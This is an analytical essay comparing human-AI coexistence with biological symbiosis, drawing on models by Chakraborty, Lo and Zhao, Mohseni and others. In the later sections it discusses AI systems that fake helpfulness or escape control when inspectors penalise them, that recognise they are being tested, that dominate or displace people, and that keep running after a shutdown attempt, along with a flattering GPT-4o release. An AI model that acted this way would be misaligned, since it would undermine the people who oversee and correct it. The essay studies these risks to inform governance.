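Here *b* is outside support, *w* is how strongly each side raises the other, and *d* is how strongly governance and other limits pull scores back. If *d* is greater than *w*, both scores settle at *b*/(*d* − *w*) wherever they start. With *b* = 1, *d* = 1 and *w* = 0.5, they settle at 2. If *w* is greater than *d*, each rise causes a larger one, and positive scores climb until something else stops them.

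Chakraborty's condition for the full society has the same form. The society is stable if the weakest restraint exceeds the strongest mutual reinforcement, and stronger governance makes this easier to achieve. But stability does not guarantee a good outcome. In the example, raising *d* to 3 makes the pair more stable but lowers both scores from 2 to 0.4.

Chakraborty also ran simulations of human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. A coexistence index is high when the first three are high and conflict is low. It reached 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. Without governance, AI came to dominate. Excessive governance prevented this but held back AI development. Under excessive governance, the society also took 85 time units to recover from a shock to governance, compared with at most 7.4 under moderate governance.

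The outcome also depended on the initial levels of AI development and governance. Of 1,225 combinations of the two, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a state in which neither side gained much. Domination mostly occurred when AI was already highly developed at the start, which suggests that governance that would have worked earlier may fail if introduced late.

Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's internal consistency, so these numbers are not forecasts. The equations assume that governance reduces conflict, so conflict predictably rises when governance is removed. When the stability condition holds, every starting point leads to the same state. The simulated society can end in three different states, so that guarantee does not apply to it.

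The two models also differ on where restraint comes from. Chakraborty assumes a given strength of governance, while Lo and Zhao require people to pay for checking and show how they might stop checking. Chakraborty's AI systems also don't compete to leave more copies, so an unhelpful lineage cannot displace a helpful one. A society could therefore look stable in Chakraborty's equations while selection among its AI systems was removing the helpfulness that the stability depended on.

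## Where the comparison with biology fails

Most of the precedents for living with AI come from biology, and so do the equations that Lo and Zhao use. A precedent applies to a new case only if the features that produced the outcome are present there too. Soybeans can punish unhelpful bacteria because they house them in separate nodules, respond to how much nitrogen each nodule supplies and control its oxygen. People could discipline chatbots in the same way only if they could keep them separate, respond to how much each one helps and control a resource it depends on. It doesn't matter that bacteria are alive and software isn't, because that isn't why the punishment works.

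The decline of the American farm horse is a reasonable warning about human wages but a poor one about human population. The number of horses fell because engines did the same work for less and because owners stopped breeding horses they couldn't use. AI could do people's work for less, but people have no owners who decide how many children they have.

### Design and foresight

Engineers design AI to produce particular results and can change it when it doesn't. As Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine*, engineers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas evolution mostly makes small changes to what already exists. This weakens precedents in which a partner can't undo earlier changes. *Buchnera* cannot recover the genes it has lost, and the clover bacteria in the fertilised plots in Michigan have been poor partners for at least 15 years. By contrast, OpenAI began to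 withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within three days of releasing it.

Human foresight weakens the comparison less in cases that did not depend on blind evolution. The acacias in Kenya reduced the nectar they gave their ants without evolving, and breeders who deliberately selected chickens for fast growth still produced lame birds.

Whether people can breed AI to be tame is disputed. Either way, Boudry and Friederich think that AI able to improve itself could plan its own evolution. No wolf or dog ever chose the traits of its descendants, so neither wild nor domesticated animals would be much of a guide to such a system.

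### Inheriting what was learned

Developers can build a new AI model from the weights of an earlier one, so the new model can inherit traits that the earlier one acquired through training. Animals mostly can't inherit acquired traits, although the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought they could. A blacksmith's children, for example, don't inherit the muscles their parent built up at work.

In their companion paper, Lo and Zhao estimate how much this speeds up adaptation. Individuals in their model choose between two actions. The first succeeds 40% of the time before conditions change and 60% afterwards. Only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions. The table shows how long the population takes to recover 99% of the growth it loses through outdated behaviour. The last column assumes two AI generations a year.

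| How the population adapts | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among fixed behaviours | 145 | 73 |
| Selection, plus inherited learning that closes 10% of the gap each generation | 22 | 11 |
| The same, plus one trial variant per generation that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 | 3 |

Whether learning speeds up adaptation depends on how well it works. If it closes only 1% of the gap in each generation, adaptation takes 223 generations, longer than with selection alone. Slow learning makes the lineages more alike, which leaves less variation for selection to act on, and it doesn't close the gap quickly itself.

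When learning is effective, precedents that took centuries are a poor guide to how long AI will take to change. They may still indicate the direction of change, which depends on what developers reward. If a faulty test leads the system to the wrong behaviour, selection on real results eventually corrects this in the model, as long as some lineage still behaves correctly. The correction is slowest when the test is only slightly wrong, because the better lineage then has only a small advantage.

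Developers can also merge parts of unrelated systems, which breeders cannot do with unrelated animals. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection is much weaker when lineages share improvements this freely. That makes any precedent in which traits stay within one line of descent, as with mitochondria, less relevant to AI. Bacteria that swap genes are a closer match. A harmful component could spread among AI systems much as the plasmid that makes Michigan's clover bacteria poor partners can spread among them.

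### Counting copies

Determining whether a partnership is mutualistic requires counting each side's offspring, which is hard for AI. Lo and Zhao report that in September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous problem about the motion of fluids. These agents could count as 10,000 individuals or as one model. If every running copy counts, the population rose sharply for a few days and collapsed when the job was done, although nothing had happened to the lineage.

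Lo and Zhao count AI populations in fixed units of computing power. This works in a model, but a company that made its AI twice as efficient could serve twice as many people without any increase in the AI population by this measure. The 27 billion chickens are clear evidence of evolutionary success, but no count of AI systems is equivalent evidence.

Sanctions against individual AI agents are also weaker because agents are easy to copy. A wasp cannot replace the young she loses when a fig tree drops her fig, but when a customer shuts down an agent, the company can start an identical one within seconds. A sanction on AI therefore has to affect the whole lineage, for example by cutting the developer's income or withdrawing the model everywhere. The logic of the soybean experiments still applies at that level.

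### Different speeds

Lo and Zhao use 50 AI generations per human generation in their examples. This difference in speed weakens the comparison with dogs, which had thousands of years to adjust to people. Theorists have argued that the slower partner benefits more, but that result depends on payoffs nobody has measured for AI.

Biological partners can also differ greatly in speed, though. Gut bacteria go through tens of thousands of generations in one human generation, a far bigger gap than in Lo and Zhao's example. People can live with them partly because the immune system responds within hours or days. A slowly evolving host can therefore manage a fast-evolving partner if its defences respond quickly. Automatic monitoring of AI could be fast enough, but legislation is usually too slow.

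Speed also gives people less time to notice a change. Suppose two AI lineages start at the same size and people reward them equally, but the one that always helps people grows 5% less in each generation than the one that never does. After 50 generations, the helpful lineage is about 8% as large as the other. Helpful AI could go from being the majority to being rare within one human generation.

### A partner made from human writing

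Brockhurst and colleagues expected most symbioses to begin with exploitation because the partners start as strangers. People build AI and train it on enormous amounts of human writing, so it is not a stranger in this sense. Antikythera, a journal about the philosophy of computing, describes language models as living archives of a civilisation's knowledge. A new model can therefore explain what people value, which no wolf could do when it first approached a camp.

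Knowing what people value doesn't mean sharing their interests, and neither does having a common origin with them. Contagious cancers, for example, can kill animals of the species they came from.

Similar abilities can make humans and AI rivals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that AI is more like an invasive species than a mutualist, because developers build it to do what people do. Mutualists usually supply something their partners can't make, as when bacteria fix nitrogen for clover in exchange for sugars from photosynthesis. An invasive species takes over a native species' role and can survive without that species.

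An invasive species reproduces without help from native species, whereas AI spreads because people buy, power and copy it. The comparison between them fits competition for jobs today, but it would fit competition for land and energy only if AI could maintain itself.

### Who predicts whom

Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, suggests that the kind of relationship that forms, its stability and the balance of power in it depend partly on which side better predicts the other. Humans have usually predicted their animals, crops and tools better than those could predict them. A shepherd knows which way the flock will run, for example, but the sheep don't know that the lorry is going to the slaughterhouse. AI may be the first partner to predict people's thoughts and plans better than people can predict it. Loewith ranks kinds of prediction, from simple rules to a speculative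 ability to read minds, and uses this scale to map what each side can do.

A price negotiation shows why prediction could matter. Suppose someone would pay up to $50 a month for an assistant that costs $10 to run. A company whose AI can predict this limit can charge $49 and keep $39 of the $40 gain. If the customer instead knows that the company would accept $11, the customer can pay that and keep the $39.

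But prediction can't be the whole explanation. Antikythera introduces the paper by asking how wheat, which has no mind, has shaped human evolution. Wheat predicts nothing, yet farmers became too numerous to give it up. Prediction also gives power only to someone who can act on it, and a sailor who predicts a storm perfectly may still be unable to escape it. The ability to act depends on what each side needs and what alternatives it has.

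Developers can also copy a model, put it in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time, which no shepherd can do with a sheep. This advantage is smaller if the model recognises that it is being tested.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by having people and AI agents repeatedly divide a sum of money. In some rounds, chosen at random, one side would see records of the other's past decisions. If Loewith is right, that side should predict better and get a larger share. In other rounds, the researchers would change what each side received if they failed to agree. If this affected the division much more than the records did, dependence would matter more than prediction. A game cannot show whether a relationship is stable. Researchers would also need to follow real customers for years to see whether the services that predict them best raise prices most or are hardest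 to leave.

### Bargaining and law

Unlike crops and microbes, people can bargain, pass laws and foresee where a partnership is heading. This weakens the comparison with broilers and working horses, which could not refuse the conditions their keepers imposed, but not the comparison with the first farmers, who could also talk and plan yet faced changes too slow for anyone to notice.

Bargaining also guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, which, as Mohseni points out, can be less than it had before the two sides met. Suppose people's lives before AI have a value of 100, and if talks broke down they would lose land and energy and be left with 60. Accepting a deal worth 65 would be better for them than refusing it, but they would still be much worse off than before AI.

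In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only because it needs their cooperation or because they could harm it. Suppose people need 30% of all resources to live as well as before. If the AI could produce 60% as much without them, their cooperation adds the other 40%, so a deal that gives them 30% is possible. If it could produce 80% without them, their cooperation adds only 20%, so no such deal is possible. People could still get their 30% if they could destroy another 15% of the AI's output in a conflict. But the AI would then be giving up resources to avoid a conflict, and would do better if people didn't exist, so this would no longer be a mutualism.

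Laws could protect people who had lost this bargaining power, but somebody would have to enforce those laws. If AI systems enforced them, people would depend on those systems instead. Lo and Zhao's paper on coevolution also describes how enforcement can go wrong. Suppose an authority limits how much a system may copy itself if inspectors judge it unhelpful, and the inspectors are wrong 10% of the time. Helping reduces a system's copies by 10%, faking help reduces them by 15%, and escaping the authority reduces them by 20%. The table shows how many copies each type of system leaves for every 100 that an unhelpful system would leave without a penalty.

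| Penalty | Unhelpful | Helpful | Fakes help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| 30% | 73 | 87 | 85 | 80 |
| 90% | 19 | 82 | 85 | 80 |

Helpful systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, unhelpful systems do better. Above it, systems that fake help do better, because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake. The symbionts in Sharp and Foster's model also evolved to fake help, so this result has a biological precedent.

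Immune cells normally share the body's interests because they descend from the same fertilised egg as the rest of it. AI monitors chosen from the population they police may themselves be bad systems, so monitoring gets worse as bad systems spread. Mohseni calculates when this becomes irreversible. Suppose good systems leave people 30% of resources and bad ones leave nothing. If monitors at first catch 60% of bad systems and confiscate everything those systems have, bad systems die out when they are less than half of the population and take over when they are more than half.

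### When the differences make things worse

The differences between AI and living things weaken the reassuring biological precedents as well as the worrying ones. Mohseni argues that very unequal partners stay together either because the stronger one still needs the weaker or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. Hosts and their mitochondria have stayed together for more than a billion years, but *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria completely after it acquired another way to do their remaining essential job.

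That organism could acquire the replacement only by accident, whereas AI developers can look for one deliberately, and companies have a reason to whenever human labour is slow or expensive. Redesign, merging and fast generations could therefore end AI's dependence on people much sooner than any comparable dependence has ended in nature.

Software can change faster than the equipment it runs on. An AI system might improve its own code overnight and still need people to mine copper, build chip factories and repair power lines. Mohseni expects AI's dependence on people to end only when AI can do all human work and robots can supply everything that computing needs, but accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing. The speed of AI research is therefore a poor measure of how soon this dependence will end.

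Mohseni accepts that an AI independent of people would leave them as well off as before if it took nothing from them. The danger comes from an AI that competes with them for land, energy and materials, whether by force or by outbidding them.

### Firms and states as the partners

Companies, not AI systems, set the prices of AI systems and decide when to release their successors, under laws made by states. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves these organisations out. Mohseni argues that if AI remains a tool, the other partner is whoever controls it, and what matters is how much those people care about everyone else.

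This weakens the comparison with a host and its symbiont and strengthens the one with livestock, whose lives depend on what the farmer can sell. It also affects human bargaining power. If several similar groups can supply what an AI company needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal, so a company could depend completely on human workers and still pay each very little. In Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as advanced chips, can stay well off until AI is almost independent, but everyone else needs protection much earlier.

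States raise a similar difficulty. Mohseni cites an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that states and economies have served people's interests partly because they relied on people's work and thinking. A government that got most of its revenue from data centres would have less need for healthy, educated workers, even if the AI in those data centres did exactly as it was told.

Firms and states are an awkward match for biological partners, though. Empires can grow and compete without clearly reproducing, which is why Boudry and Friederich list them among the marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. People also belong to these organisations and can influence them by voting, striking, suing and buying shares, while chickens have no such influence over a poultry company.

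The partner could also be a combination of people and AI. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg suggest that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual" rather than a separate agent. A firm whose AI sets the goals, hires the staff and decides what to copy would come close to this. Its managers might still sign the contracts, so outsiders might struggle to tell when control had passed to the AI.

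For now, companies and governments are better candidates than AI systems for the role of partner, because they can switch the systems off and choose which ones to copy. An AI system would become a partner in its own right if it could earn money, pay for its own computers and keep running after its developer tried to shut it down.
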